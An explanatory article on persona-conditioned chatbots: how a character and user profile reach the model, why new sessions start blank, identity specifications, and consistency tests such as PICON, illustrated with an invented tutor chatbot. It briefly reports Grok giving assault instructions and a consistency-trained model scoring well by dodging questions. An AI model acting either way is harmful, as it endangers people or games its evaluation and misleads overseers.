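# Persona-conditioned chatbots: consistent identity and recognition of the user across separate conversations

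## What a persona-conditioned chatbot is and what it carries between conversations

A persona-conditioned chatbot is a conversational program that speaks as a described character. It runs on a large language model, software that produces text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. Persona conditioning is whatever the developer does to make those predictions sound like a particular character. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) defined a persona as the character an artificial agent plays in conversation, a composite of background facts, language behaviour and style of interaction. A persona is more specific than a personality. Sun, Zhan and Such (2024) point out in *Building Better AI Agents* that bravery and cleverness fit Sherlock Holmes and Hermione Granger equally well, so a chatbot given only those two traits could slide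 from one character to the other.

Many of these chatbots also hold a description of the person they talk to, which researchers also call a "persona". *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the field by whether the persona belongs to the model, as in role-playing, or to the user, as in personalization. Plainer terms are "agent persona" for the character the chatbot is told to be and "user profile" for what it has been told, or has stored, about the user.

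Mara, an invented example, is a chatbot that tutors school chemistry. Its persona is a retired teacher who spent thirty-one years at a Leeds comprehensive, has a dry sense of humour and never gives an answer before the pupil has tried. The user, Sam, is 15, confuses moles with grams and has a test on Friday. Sam's mother shares the account and occasionally logs in to ask how things are going. Sam talks to Mara on Monday, and someone opens the account again on Thursday.

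Before a real pupil uses Mara, the developer might have a second language model play a 15-year-old who confuses moles with grams, and read the tutor's replies. This second model is called a simulated user. The same few lines about Sam can therefore serve as a user profile in Mara's input and as an agent persona in the simulated pupil's input. Sun and colleagues describe a similar use of models in teacher training, where teaching assistants practise giving feedback to simulated pupils.

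### How the character and the user's details reach the model

The predominant approach to role-playing, according to Tseng and colleagues, is for the developer to write the persona into the prompt, the text the model receives before it replies, without any additional training. The persona can be as short as "Talk like a pirate", an example from *Response Endpoint*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Model providers reserve a place for these instructions, usually called the system prompt, and train their models to give it more weight than what the user types.

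A long backstory or a year of old conversations may be too much text to send to the model with every message. The software can instead store the material outside the model, search it when a message arrives, and insert only the passages that seem relevant. The prompt often combines information about the character, the user and their past conversations. For example, the prompt in *Pet-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that play virtual pets, has slots for the pet's name and species, the owner's name, the past dialogue and the search results. It also instructs the model to use the memory text to answer questions about shared memories.

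The remaining route is further training, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that nobody has to resend the character. Even a developer who does no training gets one character this way. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, summarise a proposal by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah: a model's first training on large amounts of text lets it represent many possible characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. Mara's retired teacher is built on that Assistant. Weights are poorly suited to storing Monday's lesson, though, because every user of the model shares them.

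A user profile reaches the model in much the same ways. The mother might type it in when she signs up, or the software might extract it from what Sam says. Some systems keep it strictly separate from the character. OpenClaw, software for running a persistent personal agent, has one file for persona and tone, another for the agent's name, and a third for the user's profile and preferred form of address. It puts their contents into the system prompt on the first turn of a new session. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, a guide to the company's Hermes Agent, describes a common mix-up in which people write facts about themselves in the personality file and wonder why the user file stays empty. Nothing is copied between the two files. In Mara's case, the mistake would put "15, has a test on Friday" in the description of the teacher.

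### From learned vectors to written prompts

Li and colleagues (2016) represented each persona as a vector. A model trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation had answered three versions of "where do you live?" with Los Angeles, Madrid and England, because it had learned from many speakers without distinguishing between them. To make its answers more consistent, they learned a vector $v_i$ for each of 74,003 Twitter users and fed it to the network at every step of composing a reply. A second version, trained on television scripts, combined speaker $i$ and addressee $j$ as $V_{ij}=\tanh(W_1v_i+W_2v_j)$, with $W_1$ and $W_2$ learned matrices, so that the reply could also depend on the addressee. The gain was modest. Excluding ties, human judges found the speaker model at least somewhat more consistent than the baseline in 56.7% of comparisons. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang,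 Dinan and colleagues, 2018) replaced the vectors with readable sentences. For its PersonaChat dataset, crowdworkers wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each, and pairs of workers acted them out over 162,064 utterances. When a model had to pick the true next line out of twenty candidates, giving it its own persona raised its success rate from 0.318 to 0.509. Giving it only the partner's persona did not help (0.299), probably because people in these chats mostly talked about themselves. Human partners rated the best persona model 3.44 out of 5 for consistency, against 3.36 for the same model without a persona, a gap too small to mean much given how widely the ratings varied. The persona model scored lower for engagingness, at 3.50 against 3.88.

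PersonaChat conversations cover only a first meeting. *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (Xu, Szlam and Weston, 2021) extended them into Multi-Session Chat, with up to five sessions per pair of characters, imagined gaps of hours or days, and written summaries between sessions. Because the gaps weren't real and the worker playing a character might not be the person who had played it in the previous session, the dataset can show whether information carries over, but not whether anyone feels they are meeting the same partner again. *When Crowd Meets Persona* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2023) criticized both datasets for fixing a few attributes at the start of each dialogue and missing the long-term character a partner might come to like. Cho, Lee and colleagues instead hired actors to keep one persona across conversations with many users. Prompted models have since removed most of the engineering. Li and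 colleagues needed roughly a month of computing to train their vectors, whereas a developer now writes a paragraph. The chatbot that Xu and colleagues started from read 128 tokens (word fragments) at a time, while their conversations averaged 1,614. OpenAI's developer guide gives a limit of 128,000 for GPT-4o, already an old model, and choosing what to include in a model's input is now harder than fitting it in. Multi-Session Chat is still used to test memory, for instance in *AgentMemBench* (2026) and *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026), alongside datasets with longer histories.

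### Why Thursday starts blank

A session is one separate conversation. The model starts blank at every reply, even within a session. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the interface that programs use to call the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full conversation each time. Throughout Monday's lesson, Mara's software therefore resends everything Sam and the chatbot have written so far, plus the latest message. When Sam closes the window, the resending stops and nothing about the lesson remains in the model.

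A chatbot has nothing on Thursday from Monday's conversation unless other software supplies it. That software might resend the old messages or use a memory store, meaning saved notes or past messages that the system inserts into a later session. Anthropic has a trial feature that holds a thread of messages on its own servers, but a thread expires five minutes after the last request, so Monday's would be gone by Thursday. OpenAI offers a stored conversation object that a developer can keep using across sessions and devices. In Hermes Agent, notes that the agent saves mid-conversation go to disk at once but enter the system prompt only when the next session begins. The model has no record of its own to check any of this against. Anthropic's guide says that earlier turns need not have come from Claude, so a developer could invent a Monday conversation and the model would continue from it.

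A developer can easily restore a conversation's messages without restoring the chatbot's persona. According to OpenAI's technical reference, when a developer chains a new response to an earlier one, the earlier instructions do not carry over, which makes them convenient to swap. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes the effects of the same kind of omission on "Paul", an always-on personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The software sent Paul's persona with the command that opened a session but not with the commands that resumed one. In a two-turn reconstruction, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 while the message history stayed intact. The agent answered an ordinary greeting by treating Paul as a third party, then went back to chatting normally when the user protested.

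Agents could resume ordinary conversation without recovering the persona. Fraile Navarro reproduced the failure many times and, in 18 cases where the conversation had returned to normal, asked the agent "who am I talking to right now?" One answered as Paul and the other 17 as Claude, the model's default identity. When the software sent the persona again on every turn, 17 of 17 answered as Paul. These figures use a coding scheme he revised after the coders disagreed; the original scheme counted 0 of 18 and 15 of 17 as answering as Paul. He distinguishes a represented identity, which is present in the text, from an enacted one, which the model speaks as when it says "I". All 20 sessions that lost the persona text after a warm, in-character exchange with a human continued without visible trouble. These findings all come from one model and mostly from one piece of agent software. Personas can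 also fade during a long conversation even when every instruction remains in place, which researchers call persona drift.

If the chatbot keeps its persona text between conversations but not the messages, then on Thursday it has no record of Sam's confusion about moles or of anything it made up on Monday. For example, if Sam asked on Monday whether Mara had any pets and the chatbot improvised a cat called Bunsen, the cat is mentioned only in Monday's transcript. A persona text never covers everything, so a chatbot can be inconsistent without contradicting it. Sun and colleagues imagine a chatbot with the persona of a 21-year-old physics student from Canada that prefers bowling in one round and skiing in the next, though its description rules out neither. *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (2026) reports that workshop participants similarly treated a robot's identity over time as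 more a matter of memory and system design than of prompt wording.

Multi-Session Chat suggests that access to earlier conversations helps a model most at the start of a new one. Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model assigns to each token a human wrote; lower is better. Including earlier dialogue reduced perplexity only from 9.30 to 9.08 over the whole fifth session, but from 10.46 to 7.94 on opening messages. People returning to a conversation open with what they know about each other, which a model cannot predict without the history. On opening messages, human-written summaries did slightly better than full transcripts (7.77), but the data favour them because the workers who wrote the later sessions had used those summaries as their main reference.

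A missing user profile is the least noticeable loss, because the restored messages may reveal a good deal about Sam and a chatbot can often infer the rest. But a login identifies only an account, and Sam and the mother share this one. If the stored profile describes only Sam, it will mislead the chatbot whenever the mother is typing.

### Three questions about the same two conversations

People who ask whether a chatbot "stays the same" may be asking about persona consistency, perceived identity or user recognition. Persona consistency is how far the chatbot's words and behaviour agree with its assigned persona and with each other. A tester can examine it by asking on both days where Mara taught and comparing the answers. Perceived identity is who or what the user takes the chatbot to be, including whether it seems to be the one they met before. A transcript can't establish this, so a tester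 has to ask Sam. User recognition is the chatbot's correct use of who the present user is, what their role is and what they said earlier. To check it, a tester needs to know who was at the keyboard, which the transcript may not show.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose the mother logs in on Thursday and writes "Hi, how's it going?" The reply sounds like Mara, with a dry remark about Leeds, and asks whether moles are making any more sense. The persona is consistent, and the mother may well take the chatbot for the Mara that Sam described, but it has mistaken her for Sam. In a second case, Sam logs in and the chatbot asks about Friday's test, then mentions its twenty years at a school in Cardiff. This contradicts the persona, but the chatbot has recognised Sam, who is thinking about the test and doesn't notice the mistake. In a third case, the chatbot gets every fact right,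 matches the described manner and continues from where Monday's lesson stopped. But the company changed the underlying model on Wednesday, and the sentences have a different rhythm, so Sam asks if this is a new Mara.

Traces of the same separation appear in measured data. When Xu and colleagues gave their chatbot a memory of summaries, the share of its replies that mentioned the partner's topics from earlier sessions rose from 14.5% to as much as 33.8%. In the version that reached 33.8%, the share that mentioned the chatbot's own earlier topics barely changed, from 19.9% to 19.6%. Because a mention can be wrong, these counts don't fully test whether the chatbot recognizes the user.

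Perceived identity is also complicated because "the same Mara" can mean the same character or the same shared history. Yoshizawa and Kanai treat a persona as a reusable specification that many separate runs of a model can share, and note that two agents with one persona may build up different memories. Hundreds of pupils could be talking to the same character, Mara, on the same Thursday, but only one of those conversations would have Sam's Monday conversation as part of its history. A researcher who asks Sam "is this the Mara you spoke to on Monday?" has to make clear which meaning is intended, because Sam could reasonably answer yes to one and no to the other.

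## Deciding which features must stay the same

A developer can settle some of that ambiguity before Sam answers any questions by writing an identity specification, which lists the features that would make Thursday's Mara the same as Monday's and how far each may change. The list has to be written before the test, because a tester who has already read the two transcripts can easily excuse Mara's mistakes or count a harmless change of greeting as a failure.

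The persona text doesn't specify which features must stay the same. "A dry sense of humour" could mean one joke a lesson or ten, so a tester can't tell a breach from ordinary variation. Persona texts also tend to omit limits. *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* reviews ten studies of robots that run on language models. Nine of the ten prompts defined the robot's identity and six its task, but only three set ethical limits and none described what the robot couldn't do. Without such limits, Mara might promise on Monday to phone Sam's school and then have to break the promise by Thursday.

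The features to list are facts, traits and values, voice, role, and shared history. Each needs to be marked as fixed, allowed to grow, or free. Any contradiction of a fixed feature counts as a failure. The chatbot can add to a feature that is allowed to grow, but it can't drop or reverse what it has already told Sam without saying so. Testers ignore free features. Choosing the right mark is the hard part, and psychologists have studied a similar question about people.

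### Which changes make a person seem like someone else

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked 148 Americans to read about Jim, an accountant who receives replacement brain tissue after a car crash. Depending on the version, his mind was unchanged or he had lost his ability to recognise objects, his desires, his memories of life before the accident, or his moral conscience. Readers rated the statement that the patient "is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he had lost object recognition, 3.7 when he had lost either his desires or his memories, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience, which was the only average on the disagreeing side of the neutral midpoint.

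In a second experiment, 209 people rated how much a person would change, from 0% to 100%, after taking a pill that removed a single trait. Moral traits averaged 60.7%, personality traits 51.8% and memories 39.2%. Scores for memories varied widely, from 65.5% for traumatic memories and 53.4% for cherished times with parents to 21.7% for memories of commuting. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69.0%, compared with 18.9% for celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols concluded that memories matter to identity mainly through their connection with relationships.

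People also ranked moral traits above personality traits in quite different stories. When 118 people chose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation, they picked each of ten moral traits more often than any of ten personality traits. They chose honesty in 89.0% of its pairings and being funny in 22.9%. Another 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years, and they too rated moral changes (62.3%) above changes in personality (45.3%) or memory (36.1%).

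Feldman and Wong (2025) report a successful replication in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*. The pattern also appears outside thought experiments. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), among 248 caregivers of patients with neurodegenerative disease, loss of moral faculties did more than memory loss to make the patient seem a different person. Strohminger, who led that study, went further in PsyPost's *Neurodegeneration and identity*, saying that memory loss "itself doesn't make someone seem like a different person". Disputes about the effect remain. The review *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I* discusses criticisms of how researchers measure identity, as well as how far the finding generalises and whether it matters if the person changes for better or worse.

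### How far this applies to a chatbot

None of these participants was judging a chatbot, so *Identity from the Outside*, which is about AI copies of people's personalities, treats the idea that character matters more than memory as a hypothesis to test. One reason the finding may apply to chatbots is that Strohminger and Nichols suspected that losing one's memories might feel more drastic from the inside than it looks to a friend, and Sam, like the friend, is judging from the outside.

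The chatbot also differs from Jim in ways that count against it. Jim lost his memories of everyone, but readers of the story learned that he otherwise thought and acted as before. A forgetful friend still has a familiar face, which a text chatbot lacks, so the chatbot's manner and its memory of Sam matter more. A chatbot that loses Monday's lesson has forgotten the person who is judging it, which is closer to failing to recognise a loved one than to forgetting a commute. On the pill scale, that would put the loss among the moral traits.

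*Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* reports on a workshop where robotics researchers put memory first. One group thought a persona could last over the long term only as far as the model's limited context allowed. Another said a language model could not sustain continuity without a record of past interactions and their order. The researchers also doubted that users can read a robot's personality reliably, since people often miss subtle cues. This evidence is thin because the 27 experts answered the survey in three groups, giving only three sets of answers. It also concerns what engineers must build, whereas Strohminger and Nichols studied what makes observers judge that a person's identity has changed. Memory could easily be harder to engineer even if losing values would do more damage.

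On a cautious reading, Mara's values should stay fixed, memories that concern Sam should be protected almost as strictly, and trivia can be forgotten. Dry humour is a harder case because people thought being funny was dispensable in a reincarnated human, but it may be one of the few things by which Sam can recognise Mara.

### Five conditions that must all hold

Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, proposes five conditions for an AI system to remain the same conversational partner across gaps in time:

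- **Memory.** A user who mentions a food allergy in the first session should not have to repeat it when the fifth turns to meal planning. The system must also place facts in the right order and leave them out where they are irrelevant.
- **Goals.** Accuracy and safety keep their priority over pleasing the user, and unfinished objectives carry over. Mara would meet this condition if Sam begged for an answer the night before the test and still had to try first.
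- **Self-correction.** The system notices its own contradictions, and corrections stay in force. In Natangelo's example, a user has favism, an inherited condition that makes some drugs dangerous. The system suggests aspirin, the user objects, and the system suggests another drug with the same kind of warning.
- **Voice.** This covers both manner and opinions. Either may change, but the system has to say that it is changing and, for an opinion, give a reason.
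- **Role.** An assistant that says it does not diagnose must not later prescribe an antibiotic. Nor may a neutral research assistant turn into a life coach by the third session and a supportive friend by the fifth.

Natangelo treats all five as necessary, so excellent recall cannot make up for an inconsistent role. He also rules out what he calls "stateless sameness", in which a chatbot starts every conversation from an identical persona but carries nothing forward. Such a chatbot fails because the commitments it makes in one conversation don't constrain it in later ones.

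The proposal has no supporting data, pass mark or minimum time span. Natangelo illustrates it with four public incidents, not all of which concern continuity. In one, the chatbot Grok gave instructions for assaulting a named man, an immediate safety failure that would have been just as bad in a system with no past. Natangelo also doubts that a model which rebuilds its context from text at every reply could ever pass, because he doesn't regard rereading notes as memory. A tester can set that argument aside, since most of his criteria describe behaviour that a transcript would show. For example, a transcript would show whether Thursday's lesson takes account of Monday's.

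Requiring all five at once is harder to accept as an account of sameness, because a friend who never notices their own mistakes is still the same friend. The requirement makes more sense as a standard of reliability for products whose makers promise a lasting companion or tutor, which is how Natangelo often uses it. He accepts that a calculator needs none of the five.

### A weighted comparison with the Mara that Sam remembers

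*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) models how someone who has lived with a robot for a long time decides, after an update or repair, whether it is still the same one. In Ru's account, the user has built up a picture of this particular agent with three kinds of content: how to recognise it, what it is usually like, and who it is in relation to the user. The first kind includes face, voice and movement, though a text chatbot has little more than a name and a picture. One signal can carry several kinds of content. When Mara jokes about Monday's disaster with moles, the rhythm of the joke is part of what Mara is usually like, and the subject is part of its history with Sam.

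After a change, the user compares the agent with this picture, and some features count for more than others. Ru calls a feature's influence its identity diagnosticity, and suggests estimating it by changing the feature and measuring how far same-agent judgements move. (A same-agent judgement is the user's answer to whether this is the agent from before.) Ru gives no formula, but a simple version would be

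$$M=\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ and $m_i$ runs from 0 (lost) to 1 (intact). Suppose Sam gives shared history a weight of 5, manner 3 and career details 1. If Mara invents a career in Cardiff but keeps the rest, $M$ is 8/9, or 0.89. If it keeps everything except the shared history, $M$ is 4/9, or 0.44. A plain count of features would score both cases at two out of three.

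The formula lets an intact history make up for a slightly altered voice. Ru also expects breaks in several important features at once to amplify one another, an effect that a weighted average leaves out. The last part of the model is tolerance for change. People age and learn new skills without becoming someone else, and a user may likewise accept a change that looks like normal development or that the user chose. But small changes that seem acceptable one by one may add up to a break. Ru does not set a universal threshold, because the weights should depend on the relationship. A pupil might care most about a tutor's goals and their work together, while the owner of a pet-like robot might care most about how it greets them.

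Ru says that no experiment has tested this whole chain. The support comes from neighbouring fields, including work by Strohminger and Nichols. Ru adopts their principle that features have unequal weights, but not their ranking. In research on spouses of people with dementia, a sense that the relationship had broken with its past was associated with communication difficulties and challenging behaviour, but not significantly with overall cognitive decline. This fits the idea that where a change occurs matters more than how large it is. In a short experiment by Aylett and colleagues (2013), a robot's memory of the interaction affected how competent people thought it was, but did not produce a strong sense that it was the same robot in another body. This suggests that memory alone may not be enough to preserve identity. Users' reactions to the Replika and GPT-5 updates show that changes can feel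 like a loss, but not that this mechanism is the reason. Ru says it would count against the model if feature weights and relationship type predicted nothing further once researchers accounted for familiarity, attachment and overall similarity.

The Cardiff mistake fails Natangelo's test because it contradicts an earlier commitment, but Ru would expect Sam to forgive it or miss it. A specification needs both standards. Some features should stay the same because a tutor that gets them wrong is unreliable, whether or not Sam notices. Others should stay the same because changing them would make the tutor seem like a different person to Sam.

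### Whether there is one Mara to test

Both proposals assume that "the same interlocutor" is a sensible thing to look for. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), argues that the user's sense of talking to one companion throughout a conversation is an illusion. Each reply is a separate processing event, and ten replies might come from ten copies of the model in ten data centres, with only the text continuing from one to the next. Birch compares this with a patient who sees a different doctor at every visit. Giving the next doctor a full transcript does not make them the same person as the previous one.

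Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply to Birch that two running copies of one model, unlike two doctors, have the same memories and dispositions. Their more fundamental objection is that the character exists in the exchange between user and model, so it can survive a change of machine, or even of model if the new one is similar enough to carry the character on. Their argument relies on a view associated with Daniel Dennett, that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to predict what it does. They contrast a chatbot's character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways would have no reason to agree about what Wilson thinks, whereas two users can make the same guess about a chatbot and check it against the chatbot's reply. Keeling and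 Street don't defend Dennett's view, and they leave open whether characters are conscious. They also concede that "You are a pirate" may be too thin a persona to need any psychological explanation.

Another reply, drawing on David Chalmers, compares the chatbot to an online shopping cart, which is a real virtual object that a shopper can rely on even though many machines keep it going. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto"* raises a different objection. Birch thinks the illusion is here to stay and wants to stop people inferring consciousness from it. The paper argues that users can also resist the illusion itself, and that many of the harms that worry Birch would remain as long as the illusion does.

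These views lead to different targets for a test. If Birch is right, there is no entity whose survival a tester could check. The tester can still measure how consistent the text is and how strong an impression it makes on Sam, but a high same-agent score would then measure the strength of an illusion, which a developer might not want to maximise. If Keeling and Street are right, the tester should check whether something that happened on Monday shapes what Mara does on Thursday. They argue about single conversations, but their view extends naturally to two. Monday's and Thursday's Maras could be a single character if a memory store links them, but without one they would be two characters built from the same persona. Keeling and Street also think a character can survive gradual drift but may be replaced by another in a sudden shift, so a tester would need the sessions in between as well as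 the first and last.

A developer can write the specification without settling the philosophical questions, as long as the specification separates the character, which is the same for every pupil, from the history with Sam.

### A specification for Mara

The marks below are one developer's choices. Some, such as the one for humour, are based on guesses about what Sam will notice and should change if Sam's answers show that those guesses are wrong.

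| Feature | On Monday | Mark | By Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | Thirty-one years at a Leeds comprehensive | Fixed | No other length or place |
| Teaching rule | No answer before the pupil has tried | Fixed | More hints are fine, even the night before a test |
| Honesty | Admits mistakes; says it is an AI if Sam sincerely asks | Fixed | No exceptions for staying in character |
| Safety | Won't help with dangerous experiments at home | Fixed | Pleading makes no difference |
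| Role | Chemistry tutor to Sam; reports progress to Sam's mother | Fixed | May suggest talking to an adult; doesn't become a counsellor or best friend |
| Limits | Can't see Sam's exercise book or phone the school | Fixed | Changes only if the software does, and Mara says so |
| Manner | Dry, brief, unsentimental | Fixed in kind | Fewer jokes if Sam is upset or asks for fewer; no sudden cheerleading |
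| Improvised details | A cat called Bunsen | May grow | Bunsen can acquire habits but can't become a dog |
| History with Sam | Confuses moles with grams; test on Friday | May grow | Adds new progress; keeps the test date and the order of lessons; may lose small talk |
| Corrections | Sam points out a wrong formula | May grow | The correction still holds, and Mara applies it to similar problems |
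| Unstated tastes | Nobody has asked about bowling or skiing | Free | Once Mara tells Sam a preference, it counts as an improvised detail |
| Wording | Greetings, examples, particular jokes | Free | Any wording that fits the manner |
| Underlying model | Whichever version the company runs | Free | Testers record the version; every row above still applies |

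## Testing whether the chatbot gives the same account of itself in a new conversation

A tester who has Mara's specification can open a second conversation and look for answers that breach it. The methods range from a small program that compares two sentences to an hour of questioning. Researchers designed nearly all of them for a single conversation, so a tester has to adapt them before using them to compare Monday's conversation with Thursday's.

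### Comparing two statements at a time

The simplest tool is a contradiction classifier, a small model that labels a pair of sentences as entailment (one follows from the other), contradiction or neutral. In *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran one on pairs consisting of a chatbot's reply and a line of its persona. In their example, the character drives a 2015 Honda Civic, but the chatbot answers a remark about parking by saying that it has no car and cycles instead. The reply sounds natural, and the mistake is clear only when the reply is compared with the persona. Song and colleagues trained the classifier on about 310,000 labelled pairs from a dataset that Welleck and colleagues released in 2019.

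This comparison would miss a contradiction about Bunsen, the cat the chatbot made up, because the persona text doesn't mention pets and any reply about them would count as neutral. A classifier that flags only strict logical contradictions might also accept the twenty years in Cardiff, since a teacher could have worked both there and in Leeds.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used an LLM judge instead, meaning a language model that scores another model's replies. Their judge $J(x,y)$ returns 1 if two pieces of text are consistent and 0 if they are not. For a chatbot with persona text $P$ that produces the lines $r_1,\dots,r_T$, two of their scores are

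$$C_{\text{prompt-to-line}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,r_t),\qquad C_{\text{line-to-line}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t}J(r_i,r_t).$$

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the persona. Line-to-line consistency is the share that fit every earlier line. For the third score, question-and-answer consistency, a model writes questions about the persona, infers from the conversation so far how the character would answer them, and compares those answers with the persona text. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a simulated patient with social anxiety who begins to sound keen on large gatherings. The patient's inferred answer to a question about crowds has changed, even if no single line openly contradicts the persona.

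A chatbot can do well on one score and badly on another. When Llama-8B, a small open model, played characters in open-ended conversation, it hardly ever contradicted itself (0.992 line-to-line), but nearly four in ten of its lines did not fit the character (0.619 prompt-to-line).

Abdulhai and colleagues leave conversations that span several sessions to future work. A tester could adapt the line-to-line score by comparing each of Thursday's lines with all of Monday's, but the judge's errors would add up. Suppose the judge wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of consistent pairs. If Monday's lesson had fifty lines and the errors were independent, about 40% of Thursday's consistent lines would fail ($1-0.99^{50}$). The tester can avoid this by asking the same questions on both days and comparing only the matching answers.

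### Questions that build on earlier answers

Some contradictions appear only when a reader puts three statements together. In an example from *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot names its spouse, later says that this person died in 2004, and later still gives its wedding date as June 2018. Any two of these statements could be true together, but not all three.

PICON is a method for drawing out such conflicts. Kim and colleagues based it on a declassified CIA report from 1954 about how Hungary's secret police detected false identities. A language model acts as the questioner. It starts with ten background questions from the World Values Survey, an international social survey, then asks forty more, each following up on something the chatbot has said. If the chatbot mentions an employer, the questioner might ask for a job title, then the manager's name, then the route to work.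 A second model picks out claims that a web search can check, and the questioner asks the chatbot to confirm that the search has found the right place or organisation. At the end, the questioner repeats the ten background questions, and a third model scores the transcript.

The score for internal consistency combines two quantities. Cooperativeness, $S_{\text{coop}}$, is the share of turns in which the chatbot gives a substantive answer. The non-contradiction rate is

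$$S_{\text{nc}}=1-\frac{1}{T-t^*}\sum_{t=t^*+1}^{T}\mathbb{I}(r_t\text{ contradicts an earlier answer}),$$

where $t^*$ is the first turn with a substantive answer and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The final score is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of the two is low:

$$IC=\frac{2\,S_{\text{coop}}\,S_{\text{nc}}}{S_{\text{coop}}+S_{\text{nc}}}.$$

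DeepPersona, a system that generates detailed synthetic characters, had a non-contradiction rate of 0.98 and a cooperativeness of 0.62. Its internal score was therefore $2(0.98)(0.62)/(0.98+0.62)=0.76$.

Without the cooperativeness term, a chatbot could get a perfect score by saying almost nothing. One that answered the first of fifty questions and dodged the rest would have a non-contradiction rate of 1, because evasive answers contradict nothing. Its cooperativeness would be 0.02, which would bring its internal score down to 0.04. Consistent LLM, which Abdulhai and colleagues trained using prompt-to-line consistency as the reward, had a similar problem. Training had raised its prompt-to-line consistency by 58.5% in open-ended conversation. Under PICON's questioning, its non-contradiction rate was 0.96, but only a fifth of its answers were substantive and many of the others were unrelated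 to the question, so its internal score was 0.31. The reward may not be the cause, since Consistent LLM started from a much smaller model than most of its rivals and its training covered chat partners, students and patients, but not people under interrogation.

Kim and colleagues put 63 people through the same questions. Their internal score was 0.90, higher than that of any of the eight groups of chatbots, which ranged from 0.16 to 0.81. Five of the eight groups, however, beat the people's score of 0.94 on non-contradiction alone. The people stood out because they kept answering (0.86). They also made more mistakes than a tester might expect, so requiring zero contradictions across every trivial detail would set a stricter standard than people meet. The participants were mostly Koreans in their twenties to forties whom the researchers found through other participants, so 0.90 is a rough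 benchmark.

PICON's external score combines two other measures in the same way: how often a chatbot makes checkable claims, and how often a web search fails to refute them. Character.ai, a commercial service with user-made characters, led with 0.71, ahead of the people at 0.66, because it made so many checkable claims. The score is of limited use for Mara because it covers facts about the places and organisations a chatbot mentions, not the chatbot's own life story. It could reveal that a school doesn't exist, but not that Mara gave the wrong number of years spent teaching. A tester scoring cooperativeness should not count "I can't see your exercise book" as evasive, because that is what Mara should say.

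Long questioning about one subject can go beyond what the persona text covers. In a small trial with one character from each group, Kim and colleagues spent the whole session on work or education. Some characters began giving vague answers. Others, including the one from Character.ai, improvised details and then contradicted them. The Character.ai character's internal score fell from 0.75 to between 0.49 and 0.60. Characters with broader profiles did better. This suggests that adding a few more facts about the school in Leeds to Mara's persona text would prevent some contradictions, though the trial is too small to estimate how many.

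### Asking again in a fresh session

All the scores so far come from conversations in which the chatbot could still see its earlier answers. For another test, Kim and colleagues reset the conversation and asked the ten background questions again. The questions cover:

- year of birth, and whether the speaker was born in the country or immigrated
- the language spoken at home, any children, and whether the speaker lives with parents or parents-in-law
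- highest level of education, current main activity, and field of work or study
- whether the family saved or borrowed money in the past year
- religion

Retest consistency is the share of these questions that the chatbot answers the same way both times:

$$RC=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{I}(\text{first answer}_i\approx\text{second answer}_i),\qquad m=10.$$

| System | Asked again in the same conversation | Asked again in a new conversation | New conversation, greedy decoding, shuffled questions |
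|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | no figure | no figure |
| DeepPersona | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Character.ai | 0.46 | 0.55 | no figure |
| Consistent LLM | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

A chatbot's consistency score within one conversation can't substitute for its score in a new one. Twin 2K 500, which imitates real survey respondents, repeated 95% of its earlier answers when they were included in the conversation and 79% when they weren't. OpenCharacter was more consistent in a new conversation, where it repeated 59% of its answers, than at the end of a long interrogation, where it repeated 14%. The length of the interrogation seems to be partly responsible for the lower score. But even in a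 new conversation, Character.ai changed nearly half of its answers to basic questions about itself, and Consistent LLM changed more than two-thirds.

The human score of 0.94 comes from the same-conversation test, where some people lost marks for replies such as "I already answered that". People in this study weren't asked the fresh-session questions on two different days, so DeepPersona's score of 0.92 doesn't show that it is nearly as stable as a person. People might also change some answers, such as the one about their family's savings.

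Each group contained only ten characters. The standard deviation for Character.ai was 0.22, which gives a standard error of about $0.22/\sqrt{10}=0.07$, so its gap from DeepPersona is far too large to be chance. The gap between Human Simulacra (0.87) and Descriptive Persona (0.82) is little more than one standard error and could easily be chance. Five of the groups, including DeepPersona, ran on the same underlying model, Gemini 3 Flash. Character.ai, OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM did not, so differences between these three and the other five may reflect the model as much as the persona.

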